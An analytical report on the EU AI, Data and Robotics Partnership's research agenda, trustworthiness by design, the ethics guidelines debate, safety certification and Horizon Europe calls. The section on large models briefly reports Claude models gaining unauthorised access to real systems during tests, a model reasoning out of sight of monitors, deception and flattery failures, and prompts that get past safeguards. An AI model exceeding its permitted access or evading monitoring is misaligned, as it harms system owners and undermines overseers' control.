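# Trustworthiness by design in the European AI, Data and Robotics Partnership's research agenda

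## The partnership, its 2020 agenda and the EU ethics guidelines

The AI, Data and Robotics Partnership is an agreement between the European Commission and the AI, Data and Robotics Association (Adra), an association of companies, universities and research institutes that represents the private side. The partnership aims to coordinate European research on artificial intelligence, data technology and robotics from 2021 to 2030. It belongs to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme for 2021–2027. Its founding plan is the *Strategic Research, Innovation and Deployment Agenda* (2020), a document of some 130 pages by BDVA, CLAIRE, ELLIS, EurAI and euRobotics, the five associations that later founded Adra. The agenda covers markets, skills, data and regulation as well as research, and calls throughout for AI systems to be trustworthy and for engineers to design that quality in from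 the start.

"Trustworthy" already had an official meaning in EU policy by then. In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the Commission had published the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the Guidelines), which set out seven requirements that AI systems should meet to be trustworthy.

### Who wrote the agenda, and why

The partnership originated in the Commission's Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence of December 2018, which announced a public-private partnership to bring more money into European AI and called on companies to commit large investments. The Commission wanted to build on the cooperation between the Big Data Value Association (BDVA), an industry-led group with more than 220 members, and euRobotics, which had more than 250. Each was already the private side of an earlier partnership with the Commission.

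BDVA and euRobotics wrote the first draft, *Strategic Research, Innovation and Deployment Agenda for an AI PPP* (2019), alone and released it for consultation in June 2019. For the second draft, in September 2019, they worked closely with three academic networks: CLAIRE, a confederation of AI laboratories that started in 2018; ELLIS, which focuses on machine learning; and EurAI, the federation of national AI societies, which dates from 1982. The third release followed in September 2020 under the names of all five organisations.

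The agenda changed during drafting. In June 2019 its stated vision was to boost "industrial competitiveness" and lead the world in trustworthy AI. By 2020 the vision no longer included the word "industrial", and it had added societal wellbeing and the environment. One of the five technology fields in the first draft was titled "Trustworthy Hybrid Decision Making". In the third release that field is titled "Reasoning and Decision Making", and every field now has to supply trustworthiness.

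The 2020 agenda has three layers. The outermost is a legal and social framework that covers rights and values, business value, and regulation and standards. The middle layer covers the conditions for innovation, which are skills, data and places to experiment. The innermost contains five technology fields. Four run from sensing through learning and decision-making to physical action, and the fifth covers the methods and tools that join the others into systems. The third release added a long chapter from each of the three communities. For the AI chapter, the editors circulated a draft with 16 questions for three weeks in August and September 2020 and received 196 responses, 134 of them from academia. Twelve respondents listed ethics as a field they worked in.

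### The money, and how the partnership influences it

The five associations founded Adra on 21 May 2021, according to its profile on the events platform b2match, *AI Data Robotics Association*. On 23 June, Adra and the Commission signed the European Commission's *Memorandum of Understanding for the Co-programmed European Partnership* (2021). Adra's press release, *European Commission and the AI, Data and Robotics Association sign partnership* (2021), put the joint investment at €2.6 billion, half of it public money through Horizon Europe and half private. Adra's later poster, *The AI, Data and Robotics partnership (2021-2030)* (2022), gives each half as "up to" €1.3 billion.

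The public half of the partnership's €2.6 billion is part of the ordinary Horizon Europe budget, and the private half is a commitment by Adra's side to spend on its own work. There is no single fund of that size, although *Partnership on AI, Data, and Robotics*, the founders' article in *Communications of the ACM*, refers to a budget of €2.6 billion. What counts towards such a private commitment matters a good deal. For 2017, the associations reported 6.95 euros of private money for each public euro in the earlier data partnership, and 3.6 in the robotics partnership.

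The memorandum sets the aims, the commitments of both sides and the governance, and the partnership then advises the Commission on what to fund, as EU Reporter explained when the Commission adopted this memorandum and ten others like it. The Commission writes the work programme, and national governments vote on it. The Commission then publishes calls, which are invitations to compete for money on a described topic. Independent reviewers score the proposals, and the Commission or one of its agencies signs the grants. Because Adra awards no grants, the partnership's influence comes early, when officials are choosing and wording the topics. The wording of a research agenda matters because phrases from it can become conditions that applicants have to meet.

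### The Guidelines of 2019

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which had 52 members, defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Ethical AI respects values the law may not cover. AI must also be robust, both technically and socially, because a well-meant system can still do harm by accident. The group assumed legal compliance and wrote only about ethics and robustness.

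The next level down has four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, meaning that people can find out what a system does and why. The group acknowledged that the principles can conflict. For example, predictive policing may prevent some harm, but through surveillance that restricts liberty.

The group derived seven requirements from the principles. The table lists each one next to the closest topic in the 2020 agenda. The associations did not make this comparison.

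| Requirement | In plain words | Nearest matter in the 2020 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed choices about the system, and someone can step in or stop it | Research on keeping a person "in the loop" or in command |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system withstands attacks and errors, gives reliable results and fails safely | Robust machine learning; safety assurance for robots |
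| Privacy and data governance | Personal data stay protected, and the data are sound | A separate programme on data protection, with expected outcomes |
| Transparency | People can trace and understand results, and know when they are dealing with a machine | Explainable AI, where the use calls for it |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias, and people of all abilities can use it | Tools to find bias in data and algorithms |
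| Societal and environmental wellbeing | Developers consider the effects on society, democracy and nature | Energy-saving computing; uses of AI for climate and health |
| Accountability | Someone answers for the system, auditors can examine it, and injured people can get redress | Liability for what robots do; auditing and certification |

The Guidelines also list methods for meeting the requirements. Five are technical: building rules on permitted and forbidden behaviour into a system's architecture, designing in ethical and legal norms from the outset, explanation methods, testing and validation, and indicators of service quality. The other eight are non-technical: regulation, codes of conduct, standards, certification, internal governance, education, dialogue with the people affected, and diverse design teams.

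In July 2020 the group published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a revision of a checklist in the Guidelines that companies and other organisations had tried out. ALTAI breaks each requirement into questions that a team answers about its own system, and nobody outside the organisation has to check the answers. One question is whether the team has a procedure to keep users from relying on the system too much.

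### What the 2020 agenda takes from the Guidelines

The 2020 agenda contains few explicit references to the EU ethics guidelines. The five associations cite the Guidelines by title once, in a footnote that also covers three other policy documents. One short paragraph in the AI chapter gives the three components of trustworthy AI and mentions "a framework of seven key requirements", but the associations do not list the seven anywhere in the document or assign research to each. They also do not mention ALTAI, which was two months old at the time.

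In the chapter on rights and values, the associations write that the partnership can prepare "the operationalising of ethical guidelines", meaning that it can help put them into practice. They list three actions for this: holding a dialogue among stakeholders, spreading a common understanding of European values, and linking those values to regulation, certification and standards. Later they promise to work with businesses that want to pilot guidelines for particular sectors. They also say they will take up the expert group's recommendations "as they are finalised and tested", although the Guidelines had already been final for seventeen months.

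A likely reason for this is that the agenda is organised by technology, so a requirement such as fairness is split across several headings. Ignorance cannot explain it. Barry O'Sullivan, a past president of EurAI who helped to coordinate the agenda, had chaired one of the expert group's two working groups, according to slides by another member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019). CLAIRE also counted ten members of the expert group among its supporters.

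The agenda covers most of the substance of the seven requirements, but unevenly. Privacy has its own heading in the data chapter, with results expected in the medium and long term. Robustness and explanation come up in nearly every field. The agenda treats societal and environmental wellbeing mainly as a set of good uses for AI, rather than as a duty to examine how a given system affects society. Because the associations never matched research to requirements, they left no baseline for checking later whether each requirement had received its share of the funding.

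### Being trusted and deserving trust

The associations made trustworthiness a concern of every field largely for commercial reasons. According to the 2020 agenda, people will accept AI only when they can trust it, and AI will not be widely deployed unless people accept it. In *Partnership on AI, Data, and Robotics*, the founders repeat this point and add that users must also see value in the product. On this view, if people cannot trust any one part of a product, from the data to the robot's arm, the whole product can lose its market.

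The claim that a lack of trust holds back deployment was still an assumption in 2020. The associations offer little evidence for it, and a survey they quote points partly to other obstacles. The Commission surveyed 9,640 European enterprises in early 2020 about their use of AI. In the associations' summary, the main obstacles were hiring people with the right skills, the cost of the technology and the cost of changing operations. A third of the firms named liability, data standards or regulation as major external barriers. The summary does not mention public distrust. However, the survey covered only firms, and a hospital patient or a pedestrian may care about things that a purchasing manager does not.

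The reasoning has a further gap, because trust and trustworthiness are different. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something that might let them down. Trustworthiness means that the thing, or the people behind it, will behave as that person assumes. Either can exist without the other. A driver may doze off while relying on a driver-assistance system that cannot handle roadworks, and a patient may refuse a diagnostic tool that outperforms the doctor. A survey can show whether people trust a system, but tests, audits and a record of use are needed to show whether they should.

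The associations partly recognise the difference between trust and trustworthiness. They warn that "unfounded mistrust" slows uptake, but also that people in some markets do not fully understand the dangers, such as the limits of self-driving cars. Elsewhere they conflate the two ideas. The partnership is to "understand and minimise the apprehension" of citizens while improving the trustworthiness of the technology, although reducing apprehension does harm where it is justified. According to the agenda's main statement on the subject, only some critical applications need high levels of trustworthiness, while all of them "need to be trustable". A charitable reading is that the effort should match the risk, but the statement could also be used to justify a product that inspires more confidence than it deserves. The question about over-reliance in ALTAI is meant to guard against this.

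### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger, a member of the expert group, called the Guidelines a case of ethical white-washing in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, on their publication in April 2019. Times Higher Education reported that month that by ethics washing he meant industry organising ethical debates in order to "delay, postpone, avoid" regulation. He pointed to the group's membership, which his slides list as 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers in total. He also said that he had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens, and that these were removed under pressure from other members. The final version has only a milder passage on "critical concerns".

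Olle Häggström (2019) shared the disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, though he was hardly independent, since he had worked with Metzinger on text that the group did not adopt. Molavi Vasse'i (2019), a legal critic from outside the group, reached a similar view in *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* and called the Guidelines a "procrastination of effective law enforcement".

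Defenders of the Guidelines could cite Metzinger himself, who told AlgorithmWatch in *No red lines* that no better document on the subject existed anywhere. Two years later, in an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), he still thought the basic European idea exactly right. The German think tank cep, in *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, judged the text a useful first step because its assessment list is of practical use to developers, although it wanted concrete examples added. The best reply to critics is that voluntary guidelines can prepare the ground for law. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years after the Guidelines appeared, which partly supports this reply and counts against the idea that ethics would replace regulation. But the proposal doesn't refute Metzinger's account of the red lines, or show whether a law would have come sooner without the ethical debate. The Commission also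 didn't simply follow its advisers. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, two ethicists from the group complained that the Commission had disregarded them in its White Paper of February 2020, a first sketch of regulation.

Metzinger also objected to the phrase "trustworthy AI". In extracts reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls it "conceptual nonsense", since only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. A dishonest company with robust AI is merely better equipped to act dishonestly. In the Guidelines, the expert group conceded that trust is not usually a property of machines and extended the term to all the people and processes involved in a system's life. This broader definition largely answers Metzinger's objection, and the accountability requirement and the eight non-technical methods give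 the definition some substance.

The 2020 agenda is more open to criticism because its definition of trustworthiness leaves out the company that builds the system and the organisation that runs it. The associations define trustworthiness as a property that arises from "the interaction between technology building blocks", although they say in one place that AI is a "socio-technical system" with ethical and societal dimensions.

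## The agenda's case for designing trust into the whole system

BDVA, CLAIRE, ELLIS, EurAI and euRobotics define trustworthiness as "a property of the whole system", and the rest of the agenda's technical programme follows from this definition. They say engineers must design trustworthiness in because no single technology supplies it. It depends on characteristics such as reliability and safety, and on how the system behaves in operation. A company that connects a trustworthy camera to a trustworthy learning algorithm therefore cannot assume that the resulting product is trustworthy.

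One reason to design trust into the whole system is that a machine can be less reliable than any of its parts. Suppose a machine has five components in a chain, each gives the right output 99% of the time, and the machine succeeds only when all five are right. If the failures are independent, the chance of success is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, so the machine fails about once in twenty operations even though each component fails only once in a hundred.

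Failures are often not independent. Low sun can dazzle a camera and also produce pictures unlike any that the recognition software learned from. Two components may share a power supply or a training set. Shared failures don't make the chain less reliable than calculated above. If all five components failed on exactly the same occasions, the chain would be right 99% of the time. But shared failures do make back-ups less useful. Two independent detectors that each miss a person once in a hundred times will both miss the same person once in ten thousand times. If the same glare defeats both, they may both miss the person close to once in a hundred times, so the second detector adds almost nothing.

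The 99% figure is also doubtful. Engineers measure it with test inputs, but inside the machine each component receives the previous one's output, including its errors. A machine can even fail when every part meets its specification, for example if a correct detection reaches the robot's arm too late to stop it. Such cases best support the associations' claim, because testing each part alone would not reveal them.

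### One robot, five fields

In one of the associations' examples, a robot hands a tool to a worker at the top of a ladder, a task that uses all five of the agenda's technology fields.

The robot first has to find the worker. For sensing, the associations propose sensors that can be certified for use near people, body pose detection, and software that combines vision with touch and sound. The robot must then recognise a screwdriver and grip it properly. Few recordings of people on ladders exist, so the learning field includes methods that work with small data sets and draw on stored knowledge about objects.

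Next the robot has to decide whether to reach out or wait. It needs a model that predicts the worker's movements, and the associations want designers and users to be able to inspect and challenge such models. They also describe "sliding" decision making, in which a person takes over more of the decision when the machine's confidence falls. For the handover, they call for motors, mechanisms and control methods that keep contact safe and are developed together with the regulations. The fifth field, systems and tools, has to combine these parts through "by design" methods, which build in safety or privacy from the start and cover the product's whole life.

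### Data

Provenance is a record of where data came from and what people have done to them since. If the robot fails to recognise gloved hands, an engineer may be able to use provenance to trace the failure to pictures from a workshop where nobody wore gloves. Quality checks should catch such gaps earlier. The associations want data to be balanced, complete, representative and properly labelled, and they want tools that detect "concept drift", a change in the world that leaves the training data out of date.

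The robot's camera also records people, and attackers can extract parts of the training data from several types of learned model. With federated learning, the recordings stay at each factory. The factory trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model's numerical settings to a central server, which combines them with those from other factories. The associations favour this because large collections of personal data make it easier to identify people in anonymous records. The protection is incomplete, since the changes can still reveal something about the recordings.

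Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on such leaks. Take a procedure M that adds random noise to its answers, and two data sets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less any answer can depend on one person. Suppose a company publishes the number of its workers who have back pain. Adding or removing one worker changes the count by at most 1. The standard method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak, with scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.5 the scale is 2, and the published figure will be within 6 of the true one about 95% of the time. One worker's record can then change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65.

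An error of 6 hardly matters in a count of 5,000 but ruins a count of 8, so privacy reduces accuracy most where groups are small. Repeated questions also weaken the guarantee. Ten such counts have a combined ε of 5, which allows one person's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 148. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from one person's participation but leaves people free to draw any conclusion about the group. The associations are therefore wrong to describe it as aiming to guarantee "an explicit and limited list of conclusions".

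### Learning and reasoning

Robust training prepares a model for conditions that differ from those in its data. One version that the associations describe uses deliberately altered examples. Typically, a program searches for the small change to each picture that would cause the largest error, then trains the model on the altered picture with the correct label. This makes the model harder to fool with similar changes, but it may do little to help a robot operate in fog.

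Uncertainty estimates show how likely each output is to be right. When a well-calibrated detector reports 90% confidence, it is right about nine times in ten, and the robot can slow down when confidence drops. But detectors can also report high confidence for objects unlike anything in their training data, which is when a warning would be most useful.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property for every permitted input, including those nobody tested. An engineer might prove that an arm's controller never allows fast movement while the distance sensor reads less than a metre. It is much harder to state what a network that recognises people should do, because nobody has a formula for what a person looks like. The associations' AI chapter is inconsistent on this point. One passage describes automated reasoning as providing formal guarantees for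 neural networks, while another calls formal methods "intrinsically difficult to generalise to data-heavy applications".

The associations also want hybrid systems, which combine learning with explicit knowledge. In the ladder example, a learned detector could locate the worker while a written rule forbids fast movement near them. Engineers can read and verify the rule, but it protects the worker only if the detector works. A hybrid design therefore reduces but does not remove the part of the system that nobody can prove safe.

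### Safety in robots that work beside people

Industrial robots have traditionally had a separate safety layer, in which dedicated sensors detect a person nearby and stop the machine. This prevents the robot from doing tasks close to people, such as handing someone a screwdriver. The associations accept that these sensors are highly reliable, but point out that they can only do simple detection and make robots less efficient.

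The associations propose building safety into both perception and decision making, so that the robot predicts where a person will move and changes its path. They expect this to make robots more flexible at an acceptable level of risk and to give workers less reason to tamper with safety devices.

The drawback is that safety then depends on learned perception, which is much harder to verify than a stop circuit. The associations write that safety will no longer rest "solely" on a dedicated layer, which would still allow a simple stop as a back-up. That back-up should use a different kind of sensor from the main system, so that a single failure is less likely to disable both.

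When a robot keeps learning after its release, its certificate still describes the version that inspectors examined. The associations therefore call for online monitoring and "possibly run-time certification". A run-time monitor might check the robot's speed, force and distance from people many times a second, and switch to a simpler controller if any of them passes its limit. Run-time certification would also renew the robot's safety certificate as the robot changes. The associations do not explain who would issue the renewed certificates, or how an authorised body could keep up with a machine that changes daily.

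### Why testing is not enough

The associations object to exhaustive testing because it is expensive and delays deployment. A stronger objection is that no realistic amount of testing is enough for rare failures.

Suppose a buyer wants 95% confidence that a robot fails dangerously no more than once in 10 million hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The test must be long enough that a robot at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing without a failure, so T = ln(20)/λ, or about 3/λ. The robot must therefore run for about 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years, without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 1,000 identical robots would need almost three and a half years, and one dangerous failure would raise the total running time required to about 47 million hours. Any software update that might affect safety restarts the test.

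IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, uses rates like these to define four safety integrity levels. For a safety function in continuous use, such as one that keeps an arm below a set speed, level 1 covers rates from one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours down to one in a million hours. Each further level is ten times stricter, and level 4 extends to one in a billion hours. The robot in the example is on the boundary between levels 2 and 3.

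The associations want to certify machine learning to these levels, but design methods will not necessarily fill the gap that testing leaves. For ordinary software, IEC 61508 relies largely on recommended development techniques. Many of these assume that an engineer can trace a piece of code to a requirement, but a trained network has no pieces that can be traced this way. Simulation can cheaply add many hours of testing, but those hours are useful evidence only to the extent that the simulation matches the workshop. A safety case for a learned component therefore has to combine design evidence and tests with monitoring in use.

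### Explanation or certification

The AI chapter is inconsistent about how much explanation matters. One passage calls explainable AI "a necessity" for extending AI to any field where people and machines work closely together or where someone must be accountable, such as medical diagnosis, autonomous driving and smart farming. Earlier in the chapter, the associations write that explanation plays no role in large sectors of society, and that requirements should depend on the use. They add that certifying an algorithm's safety level may have more impact than explaining its decisions.

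The two positions are compatible if they concern different uses, but both apply to factory robots. These robots work closely with people, so explanation is necessary. They are also used in manufacturing, where the associations expect the best-performing algorithm to win, "and rightfully so".

Explanation also has technical limits. TAILOR's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap*, a draft from an EU-funded network of AI research centres that drew on the 2020 agenda, distinguishes models that people can follow directly from explanations added afterwards. An added explanation may approximate an opaque model with a simpler one, or reconstruct the reasons for a single decision. Either can misrepresent the original model, and the roadmap lists how to measure fidelity as an open problem, along with the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. No one can yet completely explain the largest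 models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to practical problems on which they could measure progress.

For physical safety, the case for certification is stronger than the case for explanation. A worker on a ladder gains more from a robot that rarely drops tools than from an account of why it dropped one. Explanation matters more when a system decides about people, as in lending, because a rejected applicant needs grounds for an appeal and a low error rate does not provide them. The agenda's robotics chapter suggests connecting the two by having a learning robot explain its learning well enough to help safety assessors. But the associations do not say which should take priority when the most accurate model is also the hardest to explain.

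### The timetable

The associations set targets for the short, medium and longer term. The table gives those closest to trustworthiness.

| Field | Short term | Medium term | Longer term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Better data quality | Secure and "intrinsically safe" sensing | Sensors that adapt and configure themselves |
| Learning | Automatic filters against biased data | Privacy-preserving algorithms for distributed data | Understandable models that "open the black box" |
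| Decision making | Simple explanations; estimates of uncertainty | Dependable decisions in safety-critical settings | "Intrinsically trustworthy" decisions |
| Interaction | Agreed safety criteria for working beside robots | Safe collaboration in a limited range of tasks | Safe interaction in changing surroundings |
| Systems and tools | Standard tests; accepted definitions of trustworthiness | Tools that build systems with guaranteed performance | Assurance of autonomous systems in safety-critical settings |
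| Data protection | None | Anonymisation with provable guarantees | Encryption that resists quantum computers |

The agenda's targets have no years attached and almost no measures of success. A rare exception is conversation between people and machines, which should last ten minutes or more in the medium term and hours in the longer term. The agenda gives no comparable measure for a robust decision or a safe sensor.

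The order of the targets is also odd in places. Dependable decisions in safety-critical settings are due one stage before the methods for assuring autonomous systems in those settings, so the associations expect the systems to be dependable before anyone can show that they are. The main technology chapter lists filters against biased data as a short-term target, but the data chapter places techniques to detect and reduce bias in the long term.

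### Can a machine be trustworthy?

*In AI We Trust*, by the philosopher Mark Ryan (2020), gives a fuller version of Metzinger's complaint that only people can be trustworthy. Ryan tests AI against three accounts of trust. The affective account requires the trusted party to have feelings towards the person who trusts it, and the normative account requires that others can hold it responsible. AI meets neither condition. It does meet the conditions of the rational account, which concerns expectations about performance, but Ryan argues that this is reliance, not trust. He concludes that calling AI trustworthy treats it as human and diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

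One reply is to define trustworthiness without feelings. *Beyond the algorithm* discusses an account by the philosophers Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion, who define it as a disposition to meet one's obligations. A machine's obligations come from the functions its designer intended and those it acquired through a history of success. Goodwill can strengthen trustworthiness but is not essential. The weakness is that the designer sets many of the obligations. A robot could do exactly what its maker intended and still put workers at risk if the maker cared only about speed.

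Other writers accept that trust in machines differs from trust in people but still call it trust. *Trust in Medical AI* distinguishes trust between people from trust between people and AI, but finds that both involve reliance, ethical principles and vulnerability to harm. The EU expert group's glossary, quoted in *Trust and Cooperation*, also permits this, since it lets trust mean simply a willingness to depend on another party in a risky situation. However, the same entry mentions beliefs about benevolence and integrity, which fit Ryan's view of trust better than they fit trust in a robot.

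*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, a study of a decision-support tool for childbirth, takes the most convincing position. It agrees with Ryan that only moral agents can be trustworthy but, much like the Guidelines, accepts calling a technology trustworthy as an indirect reference to those who make and deploy it. On this reading, Ryan's objection does not undermine the agenda's engineering, since he accepts that machines can be reliable. His point about responsibility is a stronger criticism, because the associations' definition leaves out the makers and operators.

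### Weak guarantees for large models

The other objection is that design methods cannot guarantee much about a large learned model. Engineers choose the data and the training objective, but the training process produces the behaviour, and good results on the tested cases do not ensure good results elsewhere. This objection was less pressing in 2020, when the associations could still write that every AI system performed single, narrowly defined tasks. Language models now handle a wide range of tasks, and no designer can list all the situations in which they will be used.

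Recent evidence comes from *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), by Jack Lindsey of the interpretability team at the American AI company Anthropic. Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, often generalises poorly. Efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Run-time monitoring is also becoming harder, because monitors often read the reasoning that a model writes out, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

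Some results are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced each failure significantly, and the gains carried over to tests that the agents had not used and to models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten failures already had public benchmarks, and designers worry most about failures that nobody has described yet. Similarly, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most current language models to be fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

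The best defence of the agenda is that a component with weak guarantees needs a system around it that limits the harm it can do. A robot arm can be built with motors too weak to injure anyone, whatever its learned model does. The nearest equivalent for software agents is to restrict their access to other systems, which can fail. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. A misconfigured test environment had let the models reach the internet, and Anthropic had switched off their safeguards against hacking for the tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed both its operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better containment could have stopped the models, and they might not have exploited the gap if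 they had been better behaved.

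## What Horizon Europe paid for and what the projects found

The 2020 agenda left some of its hardest problems to future research, including how to certify a robot that keeps learning and how to give firm guarantees about a large learned model. Horizon Europe pays for such research mainly through two types of grant. A research and innovation action develops new knowledge or technology, and the EU covers all of its eligible costs. An innovation action tests more mature technology in prototypes or pilots, and companies normally pay part of the costs. In its reply to a critical audit, the European Commission (2024) said that most AI projects had been research and innovation actions because most of the technology was still immature.

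### Three calls compared

Three calls carry the partnership's name and deal directly with trustworthiness.

| Call | Type | Main demands on applicants | Nearest matter in the 2020 agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021: verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency | Research | Advance one of five research areas and show the result in a use case | Hybrid systems, explanation, energy-saving computing |
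| 2023: large-scale pilots | Innovation | Test AI with end users in a chosen sector and present a business case | Places to experiment; standards |
| 2024: explainable and robust AI | Research | Build systems that explain their conclusions and signal when they reach their limits | Robust learning, estimates of uncertainty, explanation |

The 2021 call appears in CORDIS, the Commission's public research database, as *Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI*. Applicants had to choose one of five areas, which were new learning and hybrid methods, transparency, energy and data efficiency, AI on small devices near sensors, and AI that can cope with large mixed groups of people and machines. Only the transparency area is mainly about trust. Robustness is one aim among many in the first area, so despite the call's title, a team could win a grant for energy-saving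 AI and do little work on verification.

The agenda's central argument is that trustworthiness is a property of the whole system, but the Commission made work on this idea optional in the call. It wrote that proposals "could also address" the scientific foundations for designing, integrating and monitoring AI systems. Applicants had to include tools for testing, auditing and certification only "as appropriate".

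The 2023 call, CORDIS's *Large Scale pilots on trustworthy AI data and robotics*, funded tests with real users. Applicants had to involve these users in setting the requirements and validating the pilot, and explain their choice of sector. They also needed a business case, which fits the argument in the agenda that trust opens markets. The Commission wanted the pilots to demonstrate robustness and trustworthiness but did not require an outside assessor, even though a team that hopes to sell its product has little reason to look for the conditions in which it fails.

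By 2024, generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, had changed the problem. In CORDIS's *Explainable and Robust AI*, the Commission called the trustworthiness of these systems "an unresolved, fundamental scientific challenge" and said that existing methods normally cannot explain why such a system gives a particular answer. A call for research is bound to stress unsolved problems, but this one covers much of the same ground as the call three years earlier.

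All three calls did keep the idea of trustworthiness by design. In each, the Commission wrote that teams need to adopt ethical principles from the early stages of development and design, but it gave no test of whether a team had done so.

In each call, applicants also had to propose ways to measure their progress, such as indicators and benchmarks. This lets teams choose measures that suit their work but makes projects hard to compare. The Commission partly corrected this in the 2024 call by expecting teams to enter a shared competition on explainability and robustness. In a 2025 call that CORDIS lists under the partnership, teams should measure their progress partly by entering international evaluation contests. Shared tests like these would show more about a method than indicators its inventors chose.

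### From the laboratory to daily use

The Commission expected projects under the 2021 call to finish at technology readiness level 4 or 5. The scale runs from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where a system has been proven in operation. A technology works in a laboratory at level 4 and in conditions similar to those of its intended use at level 5.

REXASI-PRO, a project from this call, develops autonomous wheelchairs and drones. Like the robot at the ladder, a self-driving wheelchair combines data, learned software and a moving machine. Level 5 might mean steering it around volunteers in a mock hospital corridor. A good result would be useful evidence about navigation, but it would not show how often the chair hits someone in a year of daily use or whether a tired nurse notices its warnings. SAFEXPLAIN, from the same call, works on AI in safety-critical embedded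 systems, which are computers built into machines such as vehicles. If it produces a sound method for arguing that a learned component is safe, a manufacturer must still apply the method to a product and convince an authorised body. So even if the 2021 call succeeded completely, someone else would still have to turn the results into a trustworthy product.

Often nobody takes that step. Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) describes an EU-funded project on the cybersecurity of autonomous cars. The project's plan for exploiting its results grew from 8 pages in the proposal to 117 in the final version. When auditors examined the project, they found no commercial use of them, and the Commission had no evidence that anyone had continued the work.

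### The turn to general-purpose AI

The partnership changed direction while the first projects were running. Adra published its 2025–2027 agenda in February 2024 and a revised version in January 2026. The revised *Strategic Research, Innovation, and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027* (Heintz, Belbachir and Curry, 2026) sets six priorities, or "big tickets", one of which is "Effective and Trustworthy General Purpose" technology. Following a draft of the AI Act, it defines a general-purpose system as one that people can use for many purposes it was not specifically designed for. Such systems are very different from the narrow ones the associations had in mind in 2020.

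Heintz and colleagues write that the past decade of research on trustworthy AI dealt with predictive systems, which classify or forecast, and that its algorithms and recommendations "do not apply to GenAI". If they are right, many of the methods the 2020 agenda called for were out of date within a few years.

Differential privacy can limit what a language model reveals about one person in its training data, and attacking a model with altered inputs remains a good way to find weaknesses. Defining correct behaviour is harder. Engineers can count a pedestrian detector's errors because every picture has a right answer, but a request for advice has many acceptable answers and many harmful ones, and no list covers them all.

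The editors describe several risks that follow. Chatbots invent facts, and models trained on the same few data sets share the same biases. Users can get around safeguards with carefully worded prompts or by adding a string of characters computed to defeat them. The editors also list the "absence of ethics by design" as an open challenge, although the Commission had written that principle into all three calls.

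One method they propose is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches relevant documents and bases its answer on them. Users can check the sources, but the answer can still be wrong if the system fetches a bad document or misreads a good one. They also propose neuro-symbolic AI, a form of the hybrid design in the 2020 agenda, though engineers can verify only its symbolic part. A third proposal, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations or code. It works best on problems with a clear right answer, so it helps less with fairness or good advice.

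The table shows some of the targets for general-purpose AI and for robots.

| Subject | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ever larger data sets with tracked sources | Smaller data sets of much higher quality | Minimal, verified data sets with explicit control of bias |
| Explanation | Explanations of individual queries | Adaptable explanations at several levels of detail | None |
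| Factual accuracy | Correct answers in models that handle one medium, such as text | Correct answers across several media | "Physically and scientifically correct" models |
| Robot bodies | New designs that are safe because they are light and yielding | Materials, control methods and experimental robots | Proof of reliability over a robot's whole life |

These targets have no dates either, and one of their few numbers contains an error. The short-term goal for training data is 1,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The editors call this "Exa-tokens", but exa means a million trillion, which is a thousand times more.

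Heintz and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to plan research in such a fast-moving field. They write that researchers often consider findings from 2021 out of date. Preparing a work programme that starts in two years, they add, may require predicting what will matter in three years.

### General-purpose models in robots

Another of the six priorities covers robots with "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that perceives, learns and acts through a body. Heintz and colleagues describe current robots as severely limited. Each is built for one kind of work, most have poor dexterity, and they can act alone only for short periods or in carefully arranged surroundings.

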